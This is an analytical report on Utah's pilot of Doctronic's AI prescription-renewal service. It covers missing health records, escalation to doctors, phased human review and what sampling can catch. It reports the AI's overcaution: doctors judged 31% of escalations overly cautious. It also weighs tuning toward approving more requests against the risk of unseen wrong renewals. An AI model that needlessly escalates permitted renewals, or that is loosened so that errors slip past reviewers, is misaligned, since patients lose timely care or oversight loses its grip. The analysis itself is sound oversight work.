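The quoted sentence is slightly too strong, because a rule can escalate a case when data are missing. Doctronic could require a recent thyroid result before the AI renews levothyroxine and send every patient without one to a doctor. But the AI has no access to results, so that rule would escalate nearly every levothyroxine request, and the AI would save those patients little time. Doctronic could avoid this by accepting the patient's word that the test was normal, but patients often don't know their results.

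Other critics have made similar points. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the Office in May that renewals often require individual judgment about overdue laboratory work, new side effects and newly added medicines. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a condition is getting worse. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions for this purpose, because patients who need a new prescription have a reason to come in for a checkup. If renewals no longer bring patients in, some may never get their overdue tests.

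Doctronic argues that renewals are a good place to start because many of them are simple. Its *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* gives the example of someone who has taken the same blood pressure medicine for two years. If "nothing has changed", the company argues, the renewal requires little clinical judgment. That is probably true of most such patients. But patients can't feel every change, which is partly why doctors order blood tests, so a patient's word isn't enough to establish that nothing has changed.

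### The Office's memorandum on health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's EHR. It did so in response to earlier critics, in a memorandum dated May 6, 2026, nearly four months before Jaiswal and colleagues published. The memorandum's analysis has five steps.

1. **What an EHR adds.** The Office agrees that an EHR can support a better decision. It may contain kidney results that matter for metformin, liver results that matter for statins, and trends in blood pressure and heart rate. It may also record things the patient doesn't mention, such as a pregnancy, a reaction to a single dose, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking a common type of antidepressant.
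2. **How renewals normally happen.** Many clinicians work without a full record. Emergency doctors often rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory, and telehealth companies renew medicines for people they have never treated before. In primary care, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone.
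3. **Where the comparison breaks down.** An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The AI can do neither. The Office also accepts that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.
4. **What reduces the risk.** The Office points to the choice of medicines on the formulary and to state oversight, including the doctor's review in Phase One. It also counts the harm that missed medication does and the benefits the pilot might demonstrate, such as cutting a wait of weeks to minutes.
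5. **What the state could require.** Option A would allow AI renewals only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's EHR or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other, but patients could decline both and still use the AI. Option C would change nothing.

The Office recommended Option B. Under this option, patients would get the recommendation on their first or second visit to the platform, and Doctronic would record the reasons of those who declined. The Office thought Option A would add little safety because the formulary "has already excluded" the medicines for which an EHR would matter most. It also considered Option B comparable to several existing ways of renewing a prescription and expected it to produce useful data.

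In the memorandum, the Office accepts that the AI lacks important information but argues that requiring this information would restrict access too much for too little benefit. This argument leaves the missing-data objection unanswered. It could still be a good reason to choose Option B, but it depends heavily on what the Office says about the formulary.

According to the memorandum, the formulary excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". Neither the contract's safety procedures nor its list of medicines contains this exclusion, and the list includes many drugs that doctors monitor with blood tests. The Office proposed tests for some of these drugs later in the memorandum.

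| Medicine on the original formulary | What doctors usually monitor | What the memorandum proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | Thyroid-stimulating hormone | No specific test |
| Sacubitril-valsartan | Potassium and kidney function | No specific test |
| Lisinopril | Potassium and kidney function | No specific test |
| Spironolactone | Potassium and kidney function | No specific test |
| Metformin | Kidney function and blood sugar control | No specific test |
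| Apixaban and rivaroxaban | Kidney function and blood count | Current laboratory values on file before each supply |
| Chlorthalidone | Sodium, potassium and kidney function | A basic metabolic panel, which covers all three, within 30 days of the first renewal |

The Office may have had a narrower group in mind. The formulary leaves out warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which need frequent blood tests and can do serious damage if the dose is wrong. Leaving them out makes the pilot considerably safer, but the Office's own first step gives several reasons to think an EHR is still useful for the medicines that remain.

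The proposed tests are also inconsistent. The formulary includes hydrochlorothiazide, which is closely related to chlorthalidone and has similar effects on sodium and potassium, but the Office proposed no test for it. The Office seems to have addressed the drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards named instead of setting a rule for every drug with the same risk.

The proposals would come close to making Option A compulsory for some patients. Someone on apixaban could decline both EHR retrieval and the telehealth appointment under Option B, but the AI still couldn't renew the medicine until Doctronic obtained current laboratory values. The Office could extend that approach to levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan without requiring an EHR from someone who only wants to renew an allergy tablet.

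The comparison with existing practice is a better argument about fairness than about safety. If a busy clinic renews levothyroxine without checking the last thyroid result, it seems odd to hold only Doctronic to a higher standard. But the clinic usually has the result and could look it up. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* notes that long-term treatment should include regular evaluation, which doctors can do when they renew a prescription. A pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah is also meant to be temporary, whereas Doctronic's AI could renew the same medicine several times, for 90 days each time.

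The Office may also have overstated how many patients Option A would exclude. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no useful record to retrieve. But Option A would let these patients take a free telehealth appointment instead, so it would exclude only those unwilling or unable to do that. A doctor on a video call can't see an old blood test without access to the record, but could order a new one, which the AI can't do under the contract.

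Another problem is that the Office counts the doctor's review in Phase One as a reason not to require an EHR. That reason can justify Option B only while Phase One lasts.

Option B would produce data on why patients decline to share their records, which could help the state remove obstacles. The objection, however, concerns how often the missing information would have changed the decision. The state could find out by asking doctors to review the same cases twice, first with the AI's information and then with the patient's EHR. The memorandum doesn't propose this, although the state could do it for patients who agreed to share their records.

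The state appears to have acted on at least part of the memorandum. Its slides for the medical board list "Improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's enhancements, but don't specify the requirements or whether they have taken effect.

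## How a request reaches a human doctor

The contract between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides three ways to escalate a request. The AI can pass it to a doctor, the patient can ask for a doctor, or the pharmacist can send the renewal back. The AI, patient and pharmacist have different information, so one can catch a problem that another misses.

| Who escalates | When | What this can catch | What this can miss |
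|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | From the prescription check until the AI's decision | Warning signs in the patient's answers or the pharmacy history | A problem recorded only in a blood test or a doctor's notes |
| The patient | At any point in the renewal process | A worry that the AI's questions didn't cover | A problem the patient can't feel or doesn't recognize |
| The pharmacist | After the renewal reaches the pharmacy | A conflict with the pharmacy's records or with what the pharmacist knows about the patient | A problem that depends on test results or on the AI's interview |

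### When the AI escalates

The contract names three automatic triggers: clinical complexity, conflicting information, and signs that the medicine may be causing complications.

Conflicting information is probably the easiest trigger to detect, because software can compare a patient's answers with the pharmacy history. For example, a patient may say they take sertraline every day when the history shows a single 30-day supply in six months. Complications are harder to detect because the AI has to connect a symptom with a drug. A patient on amlodipine may mention swollen ankles without knowing that the drug often causes them. Complexity is the vaguest trigger. Someone who takes nine medicines for heart failure, diabetes and gout may give no alarming answers, and the contract doesn't specify how many medicines or conditions make a case complex.

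Doctronic has described other triggers that aren't in the contract. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the AI also escalates when there are signs that a patient isn't getting appropriate follow-up care. The pharmacy history lists prescriptions, not appointments, so the AI would mostly have to learn this from the patient. On its program page, Doctronic also promises to connect patients with a doctor if their medicine isn't eligible, even if nothing is medically wrong.

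In this route, the same AI that recommends renewals also judges when to escalate. If it treats "I stopped my water pill" as unimportant, it may recommend the renewal instead of escalating. The software that monitors the conversation might catch the mistake, but if it doesn't, a person has to.

### When the patient asks

Patients don't need a clinical reason to ask for a doctor, and Doctronic must present the option clearly throughout the process. This helps people whose concern falls outside the AI's questions. For example, someone who takes losartan and hopes to become pregnant should talk to a doctor because the drug can harm a fetus, but the required assessment, which covers recent changes in health, doesn't mention pregnancy plans.

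But patients who feel well have no reason to ask for a doctor, and asking could delay a renewal they expected to get in a few minutes. It is unclear whether the "renewal process" ends when the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A patient who has second thoughts after that could still speak to the pharmacist or book one of Doctronic's ordinary video visits.

### What the pharmacist can do

Doctronic must clearly identify every AI renewal to the pharmacist as coming from an AI system. A pharmacist who has a concern can escalate it to a Doctronic physician with a Utah license and training in the program. Doctronic must also give pharmacists a direct way to reach its physicians.

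Pharmacists already contact prescribers when a prescription looks wrong, so the contract mainly adds the AI label and the direct line. Every renewal carries a physician's name, so without the label a pharmacist might assume that the physician had spoken to the patient.

The contract doesn't specify what the label must look like. If it's only a line in a notes field, a busy pharmacist could easily overlook it. Doctronic's program page calls the renewal a "standard electronic prescription", the same as one from any licensed provider, but that's in an answer about insurance, so it doesn't mean the label is missing.

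A pharmacist sometimes has information that the AI lacks. Suppose a patient on clopidogrel forgets to tell the AI about the naproxen they take for a sore knee, then buys another box when they collect the renewal. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and the pharmacist can stop the sale or call the doctor. But the contract doesn't give the pharmacist a record of the AI's interview, so the pharmacist has to ask the patient what they told the AI.

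The pharmacist's check will matter more after Phase One, when doctors will review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them. The pharmacist may then be the only health professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its pilot page that some pharmacists find the service convenient when a prescription needs reauthorization. It would be less convenient if they had to question many of the renewals.

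From Phase Two, the AI could authorize routine renewals, while the Utah pharmacist checking it can normally give only an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. An interviewee told Healthesystems that the pilot raises the question of whether AI is being allowed to make decisions that other qualified health professionals can't.

The contract doesn't set benchmarks for escalations by patients or pharmacists until Phase Two. The delay makes some sense for pharmacists, because a doctor has already approved every renewal they see in Phase One. But the figure for patient escalations would be useful from the start. If almost nobody asked for a doctor, the Office could check whether patients were satisfied or hadn't noticed the option.

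### What happens after an escalation

An escalated patient gets one of Doctronic's doctors rather than their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the chatbot transfers the patient to a doctor who works for the company's telehealth service. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that these cases go to providers licensed in Utah.

The patient's regular doctor may not hear about a renewal. Pavelle said that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their primary care doctors, although it sends the renewal data to Surescripts, where connected health record systems can find it. This seems to fall short of the duty to report to the patient's regular provider, which the contract leaves in force.

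Unlike the AI, the Doctronic doctor can change the dose, switch the medicine, order a blood test or tell the patient to stop taking the drug. The contract's ban on changing treatment applies to the AI's renewals, but a doctor who takes over works under the ordinary telehealth rules. It is less clear how this works in practice.

The contract requires only "human review and decision-making", which a doctor could do without a video visit, by reading the file and messaging the patient. In January, the service connected an Axios reporter to a doctor by video. On its program page, Doctronic promises an automatic connection to a physician and advertises video visits, but that doesn't establish that every escalated patient gets a video visit.

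AI renewals are currently free, while a video visit costs $39 or the patient's insurance copay. Doctronic doesn't say whether that price applies when the AI makes the referral. If it does, a patient short of money has a reason to play down a side effect and stay with the free service, and Doctronic would earn money from needless escalations. If Doctronic pays for the doctor instead, it has a financial reason to escalate less.

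The contract promises access "without barriers" to patients who ask for a doctor themselves, which would be hard to reconcile with a $39 charge. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a free telehealth appointment to make up for missing health records, but the proposal doesn't cover escalated cases.

Doctronic doesn't say how long escalated patients wait for a doctor, only that its doctors are available around the clock and that most renewals take a few minutes. The contract doesn't measure the time from a patient's request to the prescription's arrival at the pharmacy until Phase Three, and that measure would leave out anyone who never got a prescription. A long wait could harm someone who has run out of medicine, and the contract doesn't provide for a temporary supply in the meantime. The patient might be able to get an emergency refill from a pharmacist.

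The contract promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but sets no time limit. Some patients would need an ambulance before a telehealth doctor. Ruth would need one if her lips were swelling while she answered the AI's questions, as would someone on apixaban who was vomiting blood.

Doctronic tells people on its program page to call 911 in a medical emergency, but the contract doesn't require the AI to say this during the interview. The contract should require the AI to say it before trying to connect the patient to a doctor. The omission is more serious because the contract lets Doctronic rely on its escalation procedures instead of knowing what emergency care is available near the patient.

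### Escalation and Phase One review

In Phase One, a doctor reviews every renewal the AI recommends and also sees the cases it escalates. Ruth's routine renewal would only need the review, but her swollen lips would lead the AI to escalate her case and leave the decision to the doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce listed review and escalation as separate safeguards in its April letter to the medical board.

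The difference will matter when doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. If the AI wrongly recommends a renewal today, the reviewing doctor can still stop it, but from Phase Two the same mistake could reach the patient before a doctor looks at the case. Phase One therefore offers a good way to find missed escalations, which are among the renewals that the AI recommended but the reviewing doctor didn't approve.

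Public accounts mix up "denied" and "escalated", which makes it harder to follow how a request reaches a doctor. The contract requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI "accepted" and "denied", but does not require a separate count of escalations. Fierce Healthcare used both words for the same cases when it reported on whether doctors thought "the denial was appropriate in clinical escalations". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* described those cases as ones the AI escalated to a physician.

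A patient whose request is escalated may still get a prescription from the doctor, possibly for the same medicine at the same dose, so an escalation is not a denial. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the state's early data, but the other 28% of patients did not necessarily go without their medicine.

"Denied" could also cover requests that never reached a doctor, such as those that failed because of an unreadable label. The contract doesn't specify whether these count as denied. To show what happened to patients, Doctronic would need to report technical failures, escalations and doctors' final decisions separately.

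### How cautious should the AI be?

Doctronic says the AI escalates "whenever there's clinical uncertainty". No renewal is completely certain to be safe, so the system needs a threshold for how much uncertainty triggers escalation, even if its designers never write it down as a number. Without one, every request would go to a doctor.

A simple rule shows the trade-off. The AI should renew only if the chance that the renewal is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong renewal, is less than the cost of a needless escalation:

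chance of a wrong renewal × cost of a wrong renewal < cost of a needless escalation

**Illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose a needless escalation costs 1 unit, counting the doctor's time and the patient's delay, and a wrong renewal costs 100 units. The AI should then renew only if the chance of a wrong renewal is below 1 in 100, or 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that every escalation costs 1 unit, needed or not, and that the doctor always makes the right decision. For 1,000 similar requests, the costs would be:

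| Chance that each renewal is wrong | Cost of renewing all 1,000 | Cost of escalating all 1,000 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 1,000 | Renew |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | Escalate |

In the last row, escalating is clearly right even though 980 of the 1,000 escalations turn out to be needless. A good threshold can produce many escalations that look needless afterwards. In the early data, doctors called 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, but that figure alone doesn't show that the threshold is too strict. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because a doctor can consider an escalation appropriate and still renew the medicine.

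The right threshold also depends on the medicine. An unnecessary renewal of cetirizine, an allergy tablet, will usually do little harm. If we counted that harm as 5 units, the AI could accept a chance of error of up to 20%. A wrong renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner, could lead to a fatal bleed. If we counted that harm as 1,000 units, the limit would be 0.1%. The Office's proposal to escalate after a single "yes" to the blood thinner questions fits this reasoning, because it makes the AI more cautious where mistakes do more harm.

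Escalation can also harm patients by delaying treatment. A patient who has run out of apixaban is at risk of a stroke while they wait, so a delay of several days would be much worse for them than for someone with two weeks of tablets left. If a needless escalation counted as 2 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold in the original illustration would rise from 1% to 2%. The threshold therefore depends on the missing information about fees and waiting times. If a doctor can settle the case in ten minutes at no charge, the AI can escalate often with little harm to patients.

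The rule also assumes that doctors will catch the error. If they caught only half of the wrong renewals, escalation would prevent half as much harm and the threshold would again double to 2%. That could happen if doctors had no more information than the AI. Giving them the patient's laboratory results would make each escalation more useful.

Estimating the chance of error is the hardest part in practice. A stricter threshold can't help a patient with high potassium if the AI has no data showing it.

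### Tuning the system to approve more

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more medications after overly cautious decisions. Boyd also thinks the AI has been too cautious, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it often passes uncontroversial decisions to doctors. But the State of Utah's slides for the medical board describe the overcaution as "good". Boyd's office said in its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that reducing overcaution safely would eventually improve access to care, though it added that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

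Whether tuning is a good idea depends on how Doctronic does it. The simplest way is to raise the threshold. Suppose Doctronic raised it from 1% to 3% in the original illustration, and 100 requests each had a 2% chance of being renewed wrongly. The AI would now renew all of them, and on average 98 patients would get a correct renewal without waiting for a doctor, while two would get a wrong one. The change would remove 100 units of loss from escalations and add 200 from wrong renewals. A company that looked only at its past escalations would see that 98 out of 100 had been needless and could easily conclude that the change was an improvement.

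A better way to reduce escalations is to help the AI tell safe cases from dangerous ones. Suppose it escalates every patient on lisinopril who mentions a cough. A follow-up question could separate someone who had a cold last week from someone who has had a dry cough for three months. The AI could then renew the first patient's prescription and escalate the second's without adding risk. Oskowitz may have this in mind, since he also spoke of learning how well the system distinguishes subtle differences in diseases and of making it more reliable.

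The contract makes the AI's approval rate a benchmark from Phase One but sets no target for it. Doctronic could raise the rate by asking better questions or by loosening its threshold, and the contract doesn't explicitly reward either method. A higher rate would look like progress in both cases, so the Office would need to know which one Doctronic had changed.

Tuning also weakens the evidence that Doctronic has already collected. Doctors' agreement with a cautious version of the AI doesn't show that they would agree with a version that approves more requests. The new approvals would come from cases that the old version escalated as too risky. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about a similar problem, in which companies significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The contract allows regular updates to the AI's safety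 settings and doesn't require Doctronic to restart a phase after an update.

Doctronic could test a new threshold on old cases before using it with patients. It already has Phase One requests that both the AI and a doctor have assessed. It could rerun the escalated ones with the new threshold and count how many the AI would now renew, including any the doctor had refused. A doctor's prior review would provide a second check on new patients only if Doctronic made the change before Phase One ended.

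## The three phases from prior review to sampling

Doctronic's AI does the same work in all three phases of the pilot, but the doctor's review changes. Under the contract from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor first checks each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy (prior review). In Phase Two, the doctor checks decisions afterwards (retrospective review). In Phase Three, the doctor would check only a sample, leaving most renewals unchecked.

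| | Phase One | Phase Two | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The first 250 | The next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| Doctor's review | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Every decision, after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy | 5–10% of renewals, every month |
| Other analyses | None | None | Escalated cases every quarter; performance and clinical outcomes every year |
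| New measures | AI approval rate, concordance, technical completion rate | Escalation rates for patients and pharmacists | Patient satisfaction, time from request to pharmacy |

Each phase keeps the earlier measures and adds its own. The approval rate is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification. Concordance is the share of cases in which the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI. Technical completion means only that the prescription reached the pharmacy's system. The contract measures satisfaction with the Net Promoter Score, a common survey rating of how likely customers are to recommend a service.

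In the first two phases, the doctors also assess in each case whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history and screened properly for interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. They can judge most of this by reading the conversation. The accuracy of the medication history is harder to judge, because doctors can see that the AI asked about supplements but not that the patient forgot to mention one.

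When a doctor and the AI disagree, Doctronic analyzes the case and rates its risk on a published medical scale, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page. The rating is useful because a request for one more blood test counts the same in the concordance rate alone as a renewal that could have killed someone.

### The step from Phase One to Phase Two

From Phase Two onward, Ruth could collect her lisinopril and take the first tablet before a doctor had reviewed her case. How well the review protects her then depends on how soon it happens. The contract sets no deadline. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board in April 2026 that the review must happen "soon after" the AI issues the prescription, which could mean an hour or a week. The contract also doesn't specify what Doctronic must do when a late review finds a mistake. Doctronic would presumably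 call the patient and cancel the prescription, but a patient who has already collected a 90-day supply may not answer a call from an unfamiliar number.

### No pass mark

The contract sets no numbers for its "benchmarks", so 80% concordance would satisfy its wording as well as 99% would. Doctronic must compare the AI's performance with clinical standards and physicians' decisions, report the results to the Office, and share them with the medical board.

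The contract doesn't name anyone who must approve the move to the next phase either. Read literally, it ends Phase One after the 250th patient, whatever the doctors have found. But the Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its April letter that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in Phase One before Phase Two begins, and that Phase Three can follow only if the AI has proved safe in both. The letter doesn't define consistent safety or identify who judges it.

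In practice, the Office almost certainly decides when Doctronic may advance. The contract requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the Office prescribes, which probably allows the Office to extend prior review beyond 250 patients. The Office can also end the agreement for any reason. The contract gives the medical board the results but no vote. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 18 record a discussion of the AI pilots and of a possible working group with the Office, but no decision on when Doctronic may advance.

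Utah has set numerical thresholds for Legion Health, a mental health company with its own renewal pilot in the state. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's early concordance of 91% on recommended renewals would be well short of Legion's first threshold.

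One problem with a pass mark is that luck can strongly affect the result when there are only 250 requests. If doctors would agree with an AI 97% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test. An AI with a long-run rate of 99% would have about an 11% chance of failing. Another problem is that doctors disagree with one another, so a mark of 98% could be higher than two doctors would reach on the same cases. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other.

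These are good reasons to choose the mark carefully, but they don't justify having none. Setting a mark in advance would prevent the Office and Doctronic from seeing the results before deciding what is good enough. The Office could also use a mark other than a concordance rate, such as requiring that doctors find no dangerous renewals among a stated number of recommendations.

The contract has no rule for returning to an earlier phase, either. If Phase Two went badly, the Office could use its general powers to bring back prior review, but no particular result would require it to.

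### Do the 250 count patients, renewals or drug classes?

Published accounts disagree about the length of Phase One.

| Source | What the 250 counts |
|---|---|
| The contract | Patients |
| *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* | Patients |
| Fierce Healthcare, at launch | Renewals |
| Medical Economics | Renewal decisions in each drug class |
| JD Supra | Renewals in each drug class |

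The difference between counting patients and counting renewals is fairly small, although one patient can account for several renewals. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so the first 250 patients could generate considerably more than 250 decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* gave the shorter version, in which a clinician oversees only the first 250 renewals.

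Medical Economics reported on January 8, 2026, that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the AI can act alone in that class. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the same rule, and a spokesperson for the Utah Department of Commerce has described Phase One the same way. The formulary has nine classes, so doctors would review 2,250 decisions before the AI could act alone in all of them. Some classes could advance before others, so the AI might renew statins alone while doctors still approved every blood thinner renewal.

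The contract mentions drug classes only in the formulary and never connects them to the phases. The parties can amend the contract in writing, but neither the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nor Doctronic appears to have published an amendment to the phases. The Office's May memorandum proposed several changes to the contract, but none to the counts.

Doctronic and the state most likely agreed on the count by class before the launch and didn't publish the change. Medical Economics reported the count by class two days after the state announced the pilot, so it can't be a later response to critics. The parties have changed other things without publishing a new contract. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says they adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement" to put safety measures first. Reporters may also have misunderstood the rule,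 although what the state's own spokesperson said makes that less likely. Until the Office publishes an amendment, 250 patients is the only count supported by a signed document.

### Is Phase Two only a 10% sample?

Fierce Healthcare described Phase Two as a check on 10% of cases both at the launch and in its later article, each time after interviewing Doctronic's founders. It described Phase Three as "random sampling" without giving a percentage.

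The contract contradicts this, since it requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in Phase Two. In the contract, 10% is only the upper end of the monthly sample in Phase Three. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter also reserves sampling for Phase Three. Fierce Healthcare or the founders may have attached the figure to the wrong phase.

If Doctronic plans to check 10%, doctors would review about 100 decisions instead of 1,000, assuming one per patient. The other 900 patients would receive renewals that no doctor had reviewed, during what the contract calls an "intensive" review period. The Office could clarify this in one sentence and should do so before Phase Two begins.

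### Where the pilot stood in December 2026

In about August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One, the latest clear evidence of its phase. Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop". No public account describes any drug class moving ahead of the others.

Doctronic tells patients on its program page, updated on July 23, that a human physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". That was wrong for Phase One, and Pavelle's remark contradicts it. The page also mentions "phased review protocols", so the sentence probably describes the service Doctronic eventually wants to run, but a patient would reasonably think it describes what happens now.

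It is unclear whether the agreement continued past its first term, which ended around October 24, 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among Utah's pilots on October 9, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI. The deadline for requesting an extension had passed by then, but the term had two weeks left. Neither the Office nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension, a closure or the start of Phase Two since then.

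An extension would not be unusual, since Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the program gives companies a temporary regulated environment for one to three years. The contract required the Office to decide on any extension request before the first term expired, so if Doctronic made one, there should be a decision. If the agreement ended instead, Doctronic owed the Office a final report within 30 days, by about November 23.

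The service's continued availability wouldn't settle the matter, because Doctronic might be able to offer something similar without the agreement as long as a licensed doctor approves every renewal. But it would lose the relief in Schedule A and have to follow the ordinary telehealth rules, including the ban on prescribing solely from a questionnaire. It also could not move to Phase Two, because the AI would have no authority to renew a prescription by itself.

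The slow start delayed much of the evidence Utah hoped to collect. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence on benefits, because most measures of them belong to later phases. Faster renewals are the main reason for the pilot, but waiting times are left until Phase Three, and the pilot was still in Phase One with about two months of its first term left. The delay makes some sense, since waiting times in Phase One include the wait for a doctor's approval and wouldn't show how fast the autonomous service is. The annual review of clinical outcomes could not have taken place within a 12-month contract that began with two other phases.

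### What a clean record can prove

If the doctors review 250 renewals that the AI recommended and find no serious errors, the AI could still make serious errors that are too rare to have appeared in those 250 cases.

Statisticians put a limit on the rate by asking how high it could be before a clean record became implausible. If each renewal has a chance *p* of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

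(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 250 renewals, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

| Reviews with no serious error | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound | Errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
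|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 10% sample of Phase Two | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Phase One in the contract | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | Phase Two in the contract | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2,250 | Phase One with 250 in each class | 0.13% | 13 |

The last column gives upper bounds, not predictions of how many errors the AI will make. The true rate could be far below the bound, but the reviews alone couldn't show that. A single serious error would raise the bound to about 1.9% for 250 reviews and 0.47% for 1,000.

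Even these figures are somewhat favorable to the pilot, because the contract counts all patients who go through the system, including some who never get a recommendation to renew. At the early recommendation rate of 72%, 250 requests would produce 180 recommendations, and if none of those were wrong, the bound would be 1.7%. The escalated cases can help show whether the AI is too cautious, but not how often it renews a prescription that it shouldn't.

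The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. If doctors noticed only half of them, the bound for 250 reviews would double to 2.4%. The reviews can't bound the rate of errors that doctors can't see, such as those that show up only in a blood test.

What the Office counts as an error also matters. The doctor and the AI work together in Phase One, so the absence of harm to patients can't show how safe the AI would be alone. The relevant number for Phase Two is how many of the AI's recommendations would have been dangerous if nobody had stopped them.

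### Why the mix of medicines matters

The bound applies only to the mix of medicines that the doctors reviewed. If blood thinners make up 2% of requests, the doctors would see about five of them among 250 renewals. Five cases without an error are almost no evidence, since they rule out only error rates above about 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) The AI could complete Phase One with an excellent record mostly on statins and allergy tablets, then begin renewing the blood thinner apixaban without prior approval.

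This is the best argument for counting by class. With 250 clean blood thinner renewals, the bound for that class would be 1.2%, the same as for every other class. Counting this way takes longer. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, Doctronic would have to process about 12,500 requests to get 250 for blood thinners. The delay seems reasonable, because doctors could stop approving the common medicines in the meantime.

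The classes are still crude. "Inflammation/Pain" contains 50 entries, from cetirizine to prednisone, so 250 reviews would average five per entry. Doctors might review 150 renewals of allergy tablets and very few of steroids, and the class would advance anyway. It would make more sense to group medicines by the harm a wrong renewal could do than by the condition they treat.

Each medicine needs its own count of reviews, and a riskier medicine needs a larger one. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, the AI could renew apixaban only if the chance of error was below 0.1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 reviews of apixaban without an error, which is more than the contract requires for all medicines in the first two phases combined. Showing that cetirizine meets its 20% limit would take about 15. It would be unreasonable to insist on these exact numbers, but they show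 that a single count of 250 is far too small for apixaban and far larger than cetirizine needs.

If Doctronic changed the model or its escalation threshold after 200 patients, only the last 50 would provide direct evidence about the new version, and the bound from those 50 would be about 6%.

### What a 5–10% sample would catch

In Phase Three, doctors would see only a small part of the AI's work. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 renewals and 10 of them are wrong. If doctors review a random 5%, the chance that the sample includes none of the 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of including at least one. Reviewing 10% would raise that chance to about 65%.

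| Wrong renewals in 10,000 | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one | Chance that a 10% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99% |

If 10 renewals were wrong, doctors would need to review about 26% of all renewals to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10. The sample required by the contract would probably reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one.

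A 5% sample contains, on average, one in 20 of the wrong renewals, and the doctor reviews even that one after the renewal. Sampling can be used to estimate the error rate and notice when it rises, but it doesn't prevent the other errors. For protection, individual patients would have to rely on the AI's own escalation rules, the monitoring software and the pharmacist.

The number of cases reviewed affects how much a sample reveals about the error rate much more than the percentage does. If Doctronic handled 100,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 5,000 cases, and finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.06%. With 1,000 renewals a month, the same percentage would give 50 cases and a bound of 6%. A small service could therefore follow the contract and still learn little from each month's review. The Office could fix this by setting a minimum number of cases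 as well as a percentage.

A small sample is especially weak at catching sudden changes. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and a faulty update makes 1% of them wrong. A 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all 10 wrong renewals in the first month. After three months, 30 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and there would still be about a one in five chance that the samples had missed them all. The software that monitors every conversation might detect the problem sooner, if it didn't share the fault.

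The quarterly analysis of escalated cases wouldn't help much with this, because missed escalations remain among the ordinary renewals.

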